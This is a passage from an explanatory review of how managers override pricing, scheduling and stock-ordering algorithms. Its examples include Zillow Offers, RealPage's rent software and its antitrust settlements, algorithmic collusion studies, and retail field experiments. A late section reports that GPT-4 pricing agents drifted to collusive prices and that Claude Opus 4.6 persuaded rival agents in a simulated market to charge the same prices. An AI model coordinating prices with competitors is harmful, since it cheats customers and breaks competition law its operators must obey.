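Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, modelled each salesperson's past pricing at an aluminium retailer that sells to other businesses. They then showed salespeople the price from their own model while they prepared quotes. Profit on those quotes rose by 11%, apparently because the model applied each person's pricing policy more consistently than the person did. But the researchers calculated that salespeople would still beat the models on unusual or complex quotes, which suggests that a manager's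 limited effort would be best spent on those.

### Large errors and Zillow's failure

Averages like these reveal little about rare, very expensive mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention two made by unsupervised software that tracked competitors' prices. Such software priced a textbook at $23 million in 2011 and thousands of products at £0.01 in 2014. The second mistake cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

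Two simple pricing rules can push a book's price to $23 million. Suppose one seller's software always charges 1% less than a rival, and the rival's always charges 25% more than the first seller. Each round of changes multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24. At one round a day, a $100 book passes $23 million on day 58. Either seller could prevent this with a maximum price, and a minimum price would have stopped the one-penny sales. An employee who glanced at the listing once a week would also have noticed the textbook's price long before it reached millions.

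In 2018 Zillow, an American property-listings company, started Zillow Offers, which used an algorithm to predict what houses would sell for in a few months, then bought them for cash, renovated them and resold them. Parker and Putzier (2021) report in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that more than 100 pricing analysts checked the algorithm's figures against comparable sales.

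In spring 2021 Zillow's algorithm seemed to be offering too little for houses, the opposite of its better-known later error. Profits on resold houses were more than twice what the company had expected, and it was falling behind its target for purchases. According to court filings described in Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the algorithm had underestimated how fast prices were rising. Zillow responded with a plan called Project Ketchup to buy more houses by paying more for them.

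The analysts then lost much of their control. People familiar with the matter told Parker and Putzier that Zillow changed the system to raise the analysts' suggested prices through automatic additions, one of which could add as much as 7%. If an analyst thought a $400,000 valuation was too high and cut it to $390,000, the full 7% addition would still bring the offer to about $417,000. She could still change the suggested price, but she couldn't hold the offer down to it. Some employees complained, and several said managers ignored them or told them the model was working as intended.

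It is less certain who applied the increases. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), a court order in an investor lawsuit, describes purchasing managers raising the algorithm's price by up to 7%, rather than additions built into the system, but it summarises allegations, not findings. Hagens Berman's *Case Update* (2024), from the investors' lawyers, reports that the judge paused the case that November while Zillow appealed against the decision to let investors sue as a group. On either account, the company's leaders chose to pay more than the algorithm and the analysts recommended, so it is misleading to describe Zillow as a firm that simply trusted its software too much.

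Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021, up from about 3,800 in the second. It made an average profit of almost 6% in the second quarter, but by the autumn it expected to lose 5% to 7% on the houses it still had to sell. Overpaying on purpose would not explain all of that swing of 11 to 13 percentage points, even if Zillow had added the full 7% to the price of every house.

The housing market explains some of the rest. Annual growth in the number of houses sold in the $250,000 to $500,000 price range fell from 48% in May to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures cited by Fortune (2021). Zillow also struggled to find builders and materials and fell behind on renovations, so it held houses longer and paid more interest and insurance. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices and said that expanding the business further would be too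 risky. Zillow closed the business in November 2021, cut about 2,000 jobs and wrote down the value of its remaining houses by more than half a billion dollars. No published figures show how much of that loss came from the algorithm's errors, the deliberate increases or the delays.

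## Rent software and pricing algorithms that react to rivals

Zalando, Zara and Zillow each ran pricing software for their own business. When competing firms use the same software, or software that tracks each other's prices, whether managers override it matters to customers as well as to the firm. A landlord's employee who cuts a recommended rent from $2,040 to $1,980 may be making a mistake from her employer's point of view, but she saves the tenant $60 a month.

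RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. The government alleged that RealPage and the landlords broke competition law by sharing confidential data through the software and by agreeing to use it in a way that aligned their prices. The complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, gives an unusually detailed account of how a supplier can keep managers close to its recommendations. However, it presents only the government's side, and these allegations did not go to trial because RealPage later settled with the federal government without admitting wrongdoing.

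### How the software arrives at a rent

The complaint focuses on two products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, which covered properties with about 3 million apartments. Each day, both recommend a price for every floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments such as all the one-bedrooms in a building.

Each night the software compares the number of leases a building has signed with the number it had forecast, and recommends a price change if they don't match. To set the size of the change, it estimates how many leases the building would sign at each rent. Suppose the target is 10 new leases, and the software forecasts 12 at the current rent of $2,000 and 10 at $2,040. It can recommend $2,040 because the building would still meet its target.

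The department alleges that the software used rivals' confidential data at nearly every step. It picked similar buildings nearby and calculated a market minimum and maximum from the rents in their signed leases, after discounts. It could recommend a rent above the maximum but not below the minimum. If rivals' rents rose, it recommended an increase even for a building that was filling as planned. If a building had too little history of its own, the software used data from a similar property, and two competitors given data from the same properties would tend to get similar prices.

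Once the property manager has entered the floor-plan price, the software calculates a rent for each apartment, adjusting for things like the view and how long it has been empty. It also adjusts for when the new lease would end. If many leases already end next June, it sets a higher rent for another one ending then, so that fewer apartments come onto the market together. With a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, this adjustment also accounted for when rivals' leases would end.

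This last adjustment happened whether or not the manager accepted the floor-plan price. According to the complaint, even a landlord who overrode every recommendation would have charged rents influenced by confidential information about competitors. Counting overrides would therefore overstate how far the landlord departed from the software.

### What declining a recommendation involved

Property managers were supposed to review the software's rent recommendations by 9:30 every morning. They could accept the new rent, keep yesterday's, or enter another. They could accept many recommendations at once, but they had to decline them one by one and write "specific business commentary" for each. Managers had to cite something the model couldn't account for, such as renovations in the building, and not just a preference for another price. Keeping yesterday's rent counted as declining, so it took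 more work than accepting a new one.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule because it calls for the manager's private information, which is the best justification for an override, and discourages the small adjustments that often made demand forecasts worse. But it leaves little room for a manager who thinks the software has produced the wrong result from data it already has.

The property manager's reasons then went to a pricing adviser, who usually worked for RealPage. If the two agreed on a price, the adviser approved it within an hour. If they disagreed, for instance because the property manager wanted to cut a rent that the software recommended raising, the adviser took the matter to the landlord's regional manager, who was typically her boss. She could still decline a recommendation, but might have to defend her judgement to him or her. One client complained that RealPage had almost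 made it hard to do anything except accept. Another valued the system because it stopped property managers from acting on their emotions.

Landlords could use their own advisers instead, but RealPage had to certify them. In a course lasting several days, the advisers watched and led pricing calls with property managers and took a written exam. RealPage sometimes trained staff from different landlords in the same session. The department argues that this helped align prices, because the advisers who served as each landlord's internal check on the software had learned to use it in the same way. But any software supplier might train its customers' staff, and the course would be much less worrying if the software did not use competitors' data.

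Auto-accept could remove the morning decision altogether. By default, it accepted changes of up to 3% in a day and 8% in a week, and larger changes went to a person. Landlords could change these limits, switch the feature off, or choose a partial version that accepted as much of a recommendation as the limit allowed. Under the partial version, if the daily limit was 4% and the software recommended a 5% increase, the rent rose by 4% without a person approving it.

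The complaint also alleges that RealPage trained its advisers to get reluctant landlords to turn on auto-accept with limits of 0%, a setting at which the feature would never accept a change. The advisers could then try to persuade them to widen the limits. Internal training material described the eventual aim as clients who let the feature accept every recommendation. If the allegation is right, the supplier planned these steps in advance, whereas the firm in the winter coat example drifted towards automation through a series of separate decisions.

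### Adherence at 1%, 2.5% and 5%

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final floor-plan price was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The department also reports how many final prices fell within wider limits:

| Distance from the recommendation | Range if the software recommends $2,000 | Final prices in that range |
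|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | $1,980 to $2,020 | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | $1,950 to $2,050 | nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | $1,900 to $2,100 | more than 85% |

The first and last rows describe the same prices, but a lawyer for RealPage could use the first to argue that managers rejected at least half of the recommendations, and a lawyer for the government could use the last to argue that managers nearly always stayed close to them.

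The wider limits may capture influence that the 1% rule misses. Suppose a manager would have charged $1,850 without the software, but sees a recommendation of $2,000 and charges $1,920. RealPage counts this as a rejection, although the software raised her price by $70. The company's staff recognised the problem, and one employee thought the gap between the recommended price and the price charged was a better measure than the share of recommendations accepted.

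But the wider limits also count managers who ignored the software. If yesterday's rent was $2,000 and today's recommendation is $2,040, a manager who keeps the rent at $2,000 has refused the whole increase, yet her price is still within 2.5% of the recommendation because rents don't usually change much overnight. Even a manager who charges $2,040 might have chosen that rent by herself after looking at the same market, so a price close to the recommendation doesn't prove that the software influenced it. A better measure would be the share of each recommended change that managers adopted, which would be zero in the first example. RealPage would still need an experiment like Zalando's to show what managers would have charged without the software.

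RealPage disputes the government's account of its effects, insisting that the data it used had historically pushed rents lower, according to The Real Deal (2025), a property news outlet. Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said the software helped landlords make "informed, independent decisions". Fortune (2025) also notes that landlords do not have to follow the software's suggestions. They do have that formal right, but the complaint is mostly about how much trouble it took to reject one.

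Outside research partly supports RealPage. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that American landlords with pricing software raised rents more than other landlords in good times and cut them more in bad times, which is consistent with the software helping them respond to demand. However, their model of the market fitted the data better when it assumed some coordination between users of the software. They estimated that this coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost to affected renters at about $70 a month. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been under ordinary competition, and neither study measured how often property managers overrode the software.

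### What RealPage agreed to change

RealPage and the federal government settled in November 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information*, the main terms bar the software from using competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions. For instance, if a new building lacks two years of its own records, the software can sometimes use data from a property in another metropolitan area.

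RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The models cannot pick out geographic effects narrower than a state. These limits are meant to let the software learn how renters generally respond to a higher renewal offer, but not what the building across the street is charging this month.

Under other terms, RealPage must not prohibit, discourage or impede overrides, or give landlords incentives to accept recommended prices. It also can't reward its own staff for getting landlords to accept. RealPage may keep offering auto-accept only if each user sets the limits individually, which rules out the old defaults of 3% and 8%. The limits on recommendations must also be symmetrical, so if the software can go 5% above the top of its price range, the landlord must be able to let it go 5% below the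 bottom.

These terms protect landlords from pressure by RealPage, but they give property managers no new protection from their own employers. A landlord may set very wide auto-accept limits and use the software to record why its staff declined recommendations. A regional manager who dislikes rent cuts can presumably still ask about each one. RealPage's advisers can also keep discussing prices with individual landlords, as long as they use only public data or that landlord's own data.

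A monitor selected by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The government can also inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. The terms do not require RealPage to publish how many recommendations landlords override, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether making recommendations easier to decline has changed any rents.

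### The cases and new state laws by late 2026

A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage by 19 May 2026, when Dixon (2026) reported the decision in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage argued that this left the states with nothing to sue over, and the states disagreed. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reported on 2 October that the court had refused to dismiss the states' case.

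Landlords have mostly settled separately. On 2 March, a judge approved the federal agreement with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million. LivCor, a landlord owned by Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states the same amount in a deal that a judge approved in June (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

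In July 2026 the government proposed a settlement with a third landlord, Willow Bridge, which has its own pricing software. Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), Willow Bridge could not use outside software if it was required or paid to accept the recommended rents. It also could not use software with a built-in price floor, unless Willow Bridge or the building's owner set the floor by hand without using competitors' confidential data. It could still buy the version of RealPage's software that complies with RealPage's own settlement.

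Renters brought a separate group of lawsuits in Tennessee, where the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, Strupp (2026) reported on 3 November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 in properties licensed for RealPage's pricing software, and the defendants deny wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements prevent five other attorneys general from claiming damages for their residents, but Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that they can still seek fines and court orders.

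Some states have also changed the law. In October 2025, New York passed a ban on landlords' use of software that combines data from several owners to recommend rents. The ban is concerned mainly with the source of the recommendation, and it applies even if a landlord's staff are free to reject it. California passed a broader law the same month, covering pricing software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids firms to use such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and separately forbids anyone to coerce another business into adopting the price it recommends.

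### How software can learn a high price

Prices may rise even if competing firms don't share software or data. If each firm uses an algorithm that learns from its own profits, the algorithms may settle on high prices that no manager or programmer chose.

Economists have studied this mostly with Q-learning, a simple method in which software keeps a table of scores. Each score, Q(s,a), estimates the total profit that will follow from charging price a in situation s. The situation might be the prices that both firms charged last week. After each round, the software updates the score for the price it has just tried:

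Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[π + δ·max Q(s′,a′)]

Here π is the profit from this round, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′,a′) is the best score available in that situation. The discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. The learning rate α, which is unrelated to Zalando's α, sets how much one result can change the old score.

Suppose two shops both charged €100 for the same coat last week, and one shop's software keeps its price there. The software's current score for that choice is 400, the shop earns €30, and the best score in the new situation is 420. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, the new score is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × (30 + 0.95 × 420), or 402.9. This is slightly higher than before, so €100 is a little more likely to have the highest score next time.

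If the software had tried €90 instead, it might have taken customers from its rival and earned €45. But if the rival then cut its own price, the best score in the new situation might be only 350. The score for undercutting, again starting from 400, would then fall to 397.75, even though undercutting earned €15 more that week. The software needs no concept of retaliation and no communication with the rival to learn this.

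Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two such programs compete in a simulated market. Each had 15 possible prices and remembered one round, so its table had 3,375 scores. The programs tried prices at random at first, then less and less often as they learned. Once they settled down, they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn above the competitive level. The figure was about 85% in the main example with two firms, and fell to 64% with three and 56% with four.

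High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices gradually rose again over the next few rounds. The program that cut first usually made less profit than if it had left its price alone, which is how a cartel discourages its members from undercutting.

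A manager's override would work much like that forced cut. If she lowers a price against the software's advice, the rival's software may match it within minutes, and her firm will record the override as a loss. An analyst who judges overrides by their effect on profit would then have a reason to stop her from making them. The firm's figures would improve, but customers would lose the one person likely to start a price cut.

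### Objections to the simulations

In the main example, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to learn, or roughly 2,300 years at one price a day. A firm that changed its price every minute would need about 19 months, and its software would charge customers many strange prices in that time. Calvano and colleagues answer that firms could train the software in a simulation before using it. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), doubt that this makes the threat of collusion realistic, because what a program learns depends on the rival it faces, and a firm can't easily train against a competitor's secret software.

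Faster methods weaken the objection that the programs learn too slowly. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replaced the table with a neural network and found that the programs learned to keep prices high much sooner. But the effect disappeared as the number of firms grew to ten, which suggests that markets with many firms are less at risk.

The high prices may also depend on design choices that a real firm would make differently. In the original simulations, a program learns only about the price it has just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, also let programs estimate what they would have earned at other prices. Prices then ended up much closer to the competitive level. A manager who buys pricing software probably can't tell which kind she has bought, though the difference may affect her prices more than any later override.

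Calvano and his co-authors accepted part of this criticism in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They showed that learning programs sometimes settle on high prices even in markets where punishing a rival is impossible, so some of what looks like collusion is just bad learning. Which one occurs depends partly on how much the programs experiment. Customers pay too much in both cases, but the difference matters for a remedy, because better training would fix bad learning but might make genuine collusion more effective.

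Software can also keep prices up without learning anything, by reacting quickly to rivals. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied allergy medicines at five large online retailers in the United States, some of which changed prices hourly and others weekly. A retailer that changes prices weekly has little reason to cut them if it knows a rival will match any cut within the hour. They estimated that average prices were about 5% higher than they would have been if all five had set prices at the same time. Someone may have chosen a rule such as "always match the cheapest rival" without intending the higher prices that result.

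### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations have to report every price change to a public database, but not what software they use, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer which stations had adopted it.

The researchers measured how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these measures shifted abruptly at about the same time, they counted the station as an adopter of pricing software. The method makes sense because software can respond faster and more often than a person. It would also miscount a station whose new manager adjusted prices much more actively, but probably few stations hired such managers in the same few months.

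Stations might also have bought the software because they expected margins to change. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from that of other stations of the same brand. Headquarters often drives that decision, so it should depend less on local conditions. The weakness is that a brand may change other things when it introduces pricing software.

In the 2020 working-paper version, adopting the software raised stations' average margins by about 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about €1.12 to the cost of a 50-litre tank. In the journal version, margins in markets with two or three stations likewise rose only if every station had adopted the software.

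This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station estimate demand, since stations without competitors should then have gained too. Margins also took about a year to rise after both stations had adopted the software, which fits the idea that the algorithms slowly learned not to undercut each other. But nobody outside the firms saw the algorithms. The software may have followed simple price-matching rules, and the people running the stations may have needed a year to find settings they liked. The study had no data on whether station managers overrode the software's prices, so it doesn't show that the software alone kept prices high.

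### Overrides that make prices competitive

A laboratory experiment by Normann and colleagues gives some idea of how overrides affect prices in a market like this. They found that more people adopted a pricing algorithm when they could override it, and they also compared the resulting prices. Participants played competing firms over many rounds. One group set all prices themselves, a second could hand their pricing to the algorithm at the start of each game, and a third received recommendations that they could override. The algorithm had already learned to keep prices high.

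The two groups with the algorithm, one of which could override it, both had lower prices than the group without it. An algorithm that can collude with a copy of itself to keep prices high doesn't necessarily do so when some of its opponents are people, or when people can change its prices.

Such software may still do harm outside the laboratory. The participants played for small sums, while a real pricing manager may have thousands of products, a supervisor who asks about every cut, and software set to accept recommendations automatically. The complaint against RealPage describes several ways to keep overrides rare while leaving users the right to make them. If people's interventions kept prices down in the laboratory, a firm that removes or discourages those interventions could end up with higher prices.

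### Language models that set prices

Firms can now use a language model to set prices by giving it instructions in ordinary English. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a simulated market like the one in the Q-learning study. Each agent was given past prices and profits, wrote notes for later rounds, and chose the next price. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the rival.

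The GPT-4 agents reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. They didn't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice because GPT-4 had already learned a good deal about pricing in training. This answers much of the objection about training time. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models available in 2026, and it isn't clear whether stronger models would compete harder or be better at avoiding price wars.

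Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting the competitor would usually sell more of the product, though they were still above the competitive level. A manager could change her firm's prices considerably by adding or deleting a sentence that seems like harmless advice, and she would have no reason to connect the sentence with the result.

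Language models, unlike Q-learning tables, can also make agreements in plain words. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded competing agents in a vending-machine game to charge the same prices. American law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement, so it is hard to apply to two programs that each learn privately not to undercut the other. When one firm's agent messages another's to propose a common price, that looks much more like an ordinary cartel.

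A manager can at least read such messages. In the GPT-4 study, the agents' notes often referred to avoiding a price war, which is easier to interpret than 3,375 scores in a table. However, the firm bought the software so that its staff would not have to write such notes, and she would still have to read them and recognise that a sensible-sounding plan to keep prices stable might be a legal problem. If she then cut the price herself, the rival's agent might cut its price too, and her override would look like a mistake in the firm's accounts.

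## Shift scheduling and stock ordering in stores

A manager who disagrees with pricing software can usually only change the price. With scheduling software, she can either move a shift on the finished roster or change the sales forecast behind it and have the software write a new roster. Stock-ordering systems often let managers change either the order or the forecast. The best experiments are on stock ordering, and overrides lost money in one and made money in another.

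### From a sales forecast to a roster

Scheduling software first predicts how busy the store will be. According to Kronos' *About Forecasting*, a manual for one such system, the software starts from past sales, customer counts or similar records, and adjusts for events such as promotions and holidays. It then divides each day's forecast into 15-minute intervals based on similar days. In the manual's example, a store had 30, 10 and 74 customers between 9 and 10 on the last three Mondays. A simple average would predict 38 for next Monday, which isn't much like any of those counts. A manager may well remember why one Monday was so busy.

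The software then works out how much labour the expected business will require. For tasks that depend on sales, it multiplies the number of items it expects the store to sell by a labour standard, which is the time a task should take, such as four seconds to scan an item. Other work, such as sweeping, depends on floor space instead of customers. The software then calculates how many people each job needs in each interval. Firms can also set minimum and maximum staffing levels, since a shop always needs at least one cashier and a shop with 13 registers has little use for 20 cashiers.

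Last, the software looks for a set of shifts that covers these needs. The basic version of the problem is to choose whole numbers xₛ, none of them negative, that minimise

Σₛ cₛ·xₛ

while making sure that, for every time slot t,

Σₛ aₜₛ·xₛ ≥ bₜ

Here xₛ is the number of people on shift s, cₛ is the cost per person on that shift, and bₜ is the number of people the store needs in slot t. aₜₛ is 1 if shift s covers slot t and 0 otherwise. Real systems add rules about workers' availability, skills and minimum rest between shifts.

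Suppose a shop is open for three four-hour slots, and each customer takes six minutes of staff time. One employee can then serve 40 customers per slot.

| | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast customers | 80 | 240 | 120 |
| Staff needed | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Staff cost €15 an hour. An early shift covers the morning and afternoon, a late shift covers the afternoon and evening, and each costs €120. A short shift covers only the afternoon and costs €60. The shop needs two people in the morning, six in the afternoon and three in the evening. Only early shifts cover the morning and only late shifts cover the evening, so the roster needs two early shifts and three late ones. Those five people leave the afternoon one short, and the cheapest way to fill the gap is one short shift. The roster costs €660, and the manager can now edit it.

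### Changing a roster without touching a shift

The manager knows there is a concert nearby, so she raises the evening forecast by 10%, from 120 customers to 132. The evening now needs 3.3 people, which the software rounds up to four. Four late shifts and two early ones already put six people in the shop in the afternoon, so the software removes the short shift. The new roster costs €720. She presumably meant to add a late shift, but she has also cancelled someone's short shift, and she may not notice until that person complains.

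Kronos lets firms choose the fraction at which it rounds a staffing figure up to the next whole person. If the shop had rounded up only from 0.5, 3.3 would have become three and her change would have had no effect. She would have had to raise the forecast to 140 to get an extra person.

Changes to a forecast can also spread further than the manager meant. In the Kronos system, a firm can link its forecasts of sales, items and customers, so that an edit to one changes the others by the same percentage. If an office orders a large number of cakes and the bakery manager adds 20% to sales, the software will also expect 20% more customers, and may schedule more counter staff than the bakery needs. In Workday, a similar system, managers can adjust forecasts with multipliers and then click a button that creates labour demand or overwrites the existing figures. This could erase corrections a manager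 had already made to the staffing needs by hand.

It is hard to measure how closely managers follow an automated schedule. If a manager changes the forecast for a concert but leaves the resulting shifts alone, a firm that counts edited shifts would record that she accepted the roster in full.

Head office controls other parts of the calculation. It can prevent a store from editing its opening hours in the Kronos system, for example, and it usually decides how much labour each store gets. It most often allocates labour in proportion to each store's forecast revenue. *Setting Retail Staffing Levels* tested an alternative in the field and then across a whole chain, and found that extra staff were worth more in stores with high potential demand, nearby competitors and experienced managers. A manager of such a store could get more staff by inflating her forecast, but the software would then use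 a number she knows is wrong.

Better forecasts won't always fix a bad roster either. *Estimating the Impact of Understaffing on Lost Sales and Profitability* (2015) found that all 41 stores it examined at a large retail chain were systematically understaffed during a three-hour peak, and considered both forecasting errors and scheduling constraints as causes. For example, if the invented shop can't offer four-hour shifts and its wage budget stays at €660, it can afford only five people and will be one short in the afternoon even if the forecast is perfect.

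### How often managers rewrite rosters

*Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) studies the two kinds of decision together. Kwon's dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), includes joint work with Raman and Tamayo on this question, and describes it as examining how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour. This supports leaving managers some discretion, but does not imply that the average override helps. Zalando's experiments show that the same managers can make both good and bad overrides.

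*AI Powered Analytics*, a blog post by the scheduling software vendor Indeavor, cites a Harvard study of 99 million shifts in which managers overrode the AI-generated schedule for 84% of shifts. The study is probably the research by Kwon, Moreno and Raman on inaccurate inputs to scheduling algorithms, which *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* lists as a 2025 working paper.

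Indeavor blames bad data, such as out-of-date records of who is absent or who is qualified for a job. It sells a remedy for that problem, but the explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the 84% figure greatly overstates how much managers disagreed with the software. If the software gives a shift to someone on leave, the manager may have to move two colleagues to fill the gap, so one wrong entry can lead to three edited shifts. These overrides are useful, but a firm could avoid most of them by keeping its availability records up to date, without managers losing anything they care about.

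Other recent evidence comes mainly from companies with a product to sell. *Why Your Best Managers Ignore Your Scheduling System* (Lau, 2026), written for a supplier of restaurant software, reports that the managers who rewrite generated schedules are often the most experienced ones, who run the best-performing restaurants. They may have information the software lacks, but they may also have firmer habits, like the Zara managers who kept pricing by their old rule of thumb. Comparing good and bad restaurants can't separate these two explanations.

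Many managers have no automated scheduling software to override. HRTech Cube's *Legion's 2025 Hourly Workforce Report Highlights Efficiency Gaps* describes a survey by Legion, another supplier, in which only 11% used AI-enabled scheduling tools and more than 39% of managers relied on paper or simple software. The consultancy Deloitte considers auto-generated schedules common among large retailers and estimates that they save 0.5% to 2.5% of labour costs. Both accounts could be right, because large chains can generate rosters from labour standards and fixed rules without anyone calling it AI.

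An experiment at 28 Gap clothing stores tested what happens when managers have less freedom to rearrange shifts. Researchers randomly assigned some of the stores to a programme that made schedules more consistent and predictable and gave workers more say in them. Labour productivity rose by about 5%, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Stable scheduling in retail is good for business and workers*. Most swings in the stores' need for labour came from head-office decisions, shipments and promotions rather than from customers, so managers had often been rewriting rosters in response to things that others in the company already knew. The programme also paid for extra staff in some stores, so stable schedules may not explain the whole gain.

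Kwon's dissertation suggests one way that frequent changes could cost money. Inconsistent schedules may match staff to customers more closely, but they can also make workers late or absent more often. A manager who moves four people on Wednesday to suit a new forecast for Thursday may improve Thursday's staffing but have more lateness and absence the following week. Scheduling software that solves only the problem set out above would count the change as a pure gain.

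### When merchants overrule the stock tool

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer, covering 4,397 parts and 2,815 stores. The retailer's software recommended which parts each store should carry, but merchants, the staff responsible for the product range, could overrule it. For each part, the researchers applied the software's recommendation in a randomly chosen 15% of stores, even if the merchant disagreed, and let the merchant's decision stand in the rest.

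The same part went to both groups of stores, so poor sellers can't distort the comparison, as they might in Zalando's ordinary sales figures.

Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased it for products in the growth stage, but reduced it for mature and declining products. This is roughly what one would expect if merchants' private information mattered. When a part is new, the software has few sales to learn from, while a merchant may know that the car it fits is selling well. After ten years, the sales records probably contain most of the information she could add.

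The retailer could therefore do better than a general right to override or a general ban by keeping the right for growing products and restricting it for older ones. Exception rules can't detect a manager's private information, but this one doesn't need to, because a product's stage is visible in the sales data and gives a fair idea of where private information is likely to be useful.

Another study at a car-parts retailer suggests that managers don't apply such a rule by themselves. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an FM magazine article by the accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole, describes a firm with nearly half a million parts, of which an average store can hold about 25,000. In the product category they studied, managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. Roughly four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions,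 were probably mistakes. In about another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation that they could possibly have improved.

The researchers still see value in managers' judgement, because it improved decisions about new products and those with volatile demand. Managers seem to have had some idea of where they were useful, since they intervened more often in these cases, but the difference was small. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to about 50%.

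Some of the bad overrides came from pressure by independent store owners. The firm supplied their stores as well as its own, and these owners were careful with cash and tended to see the model as a sales ploy. Only 7% of managers' overrides for company stores were downward, meaning that the manager kept out a part the model recommended stocking, compared with 37% for independent stores. The researchers count this as worse decision-making because many of those parts would probably have sold, though an owner who has to pay for unsold parts might reasonably disagree.

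### Correcting the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan and colleagues, 2025) reports another large field experiment at a spare-parts chain, with the opposite result. This time merchants could change the forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out the stock. Their adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. The gains were greatest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of research in the journal *Management Science*.

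Changing a forecast may make better use of what merchants know than overruling the final decision. A merchant might correctly expect demand for a part to rise but be unable to work out how many each store should hold, given the margin, the delivery time and the cost of storage. If she edits the forecast, the software still does that calculation, which she would have to do herself if she overruled the decision.

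Some laboratory evidence supports this explanation. The same overview describes eight experiments by Flicker (2025) with a method that takes managers' forecasts, corrects them for the managers' usual biases and then calculates the orders. The method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms it was compared with. But the two field experiments also differed in other ways. One concerned whether a store carried a part at all, rather than how much demand to plan for. Nobody has randomly given some merchants access to the forecast and others access to the final decision.

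Kesavan and colleagues had data on both forecast accuracy and profit, and found that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily bring more profit. As an invented example, suppose the software expects a store to sell 10 of a part, the merchant changes this to 15, and customers want 12. The software's forecast is off by two and hers by three. Each sale earns €40, and each unsold part costs €5 to keep. If the store stocks exactly the number forecast, it makes €400 with the software's forecast. With hers, it makes €480 from 12 sales, less €15 for the three unsold parts, or €465. A firm that judged her by accuracy would tell her to stop changing the forecasts, even though her change raised profit by €65.

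The example assumes a rather crude ordering system. A good one already stocks more than the forecast when running out is expensive, so a merchant who inflates the forecast for the same reason corrects for it twice. Still, the example limits what one can conclude from the demand-planning studies described earlier, which judged adjustments by their accuracy. Some of the adjustments that made forecasts worse may have raised profit, and not all the accurate ones necessarily did.

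### Ordering early and ordering too much

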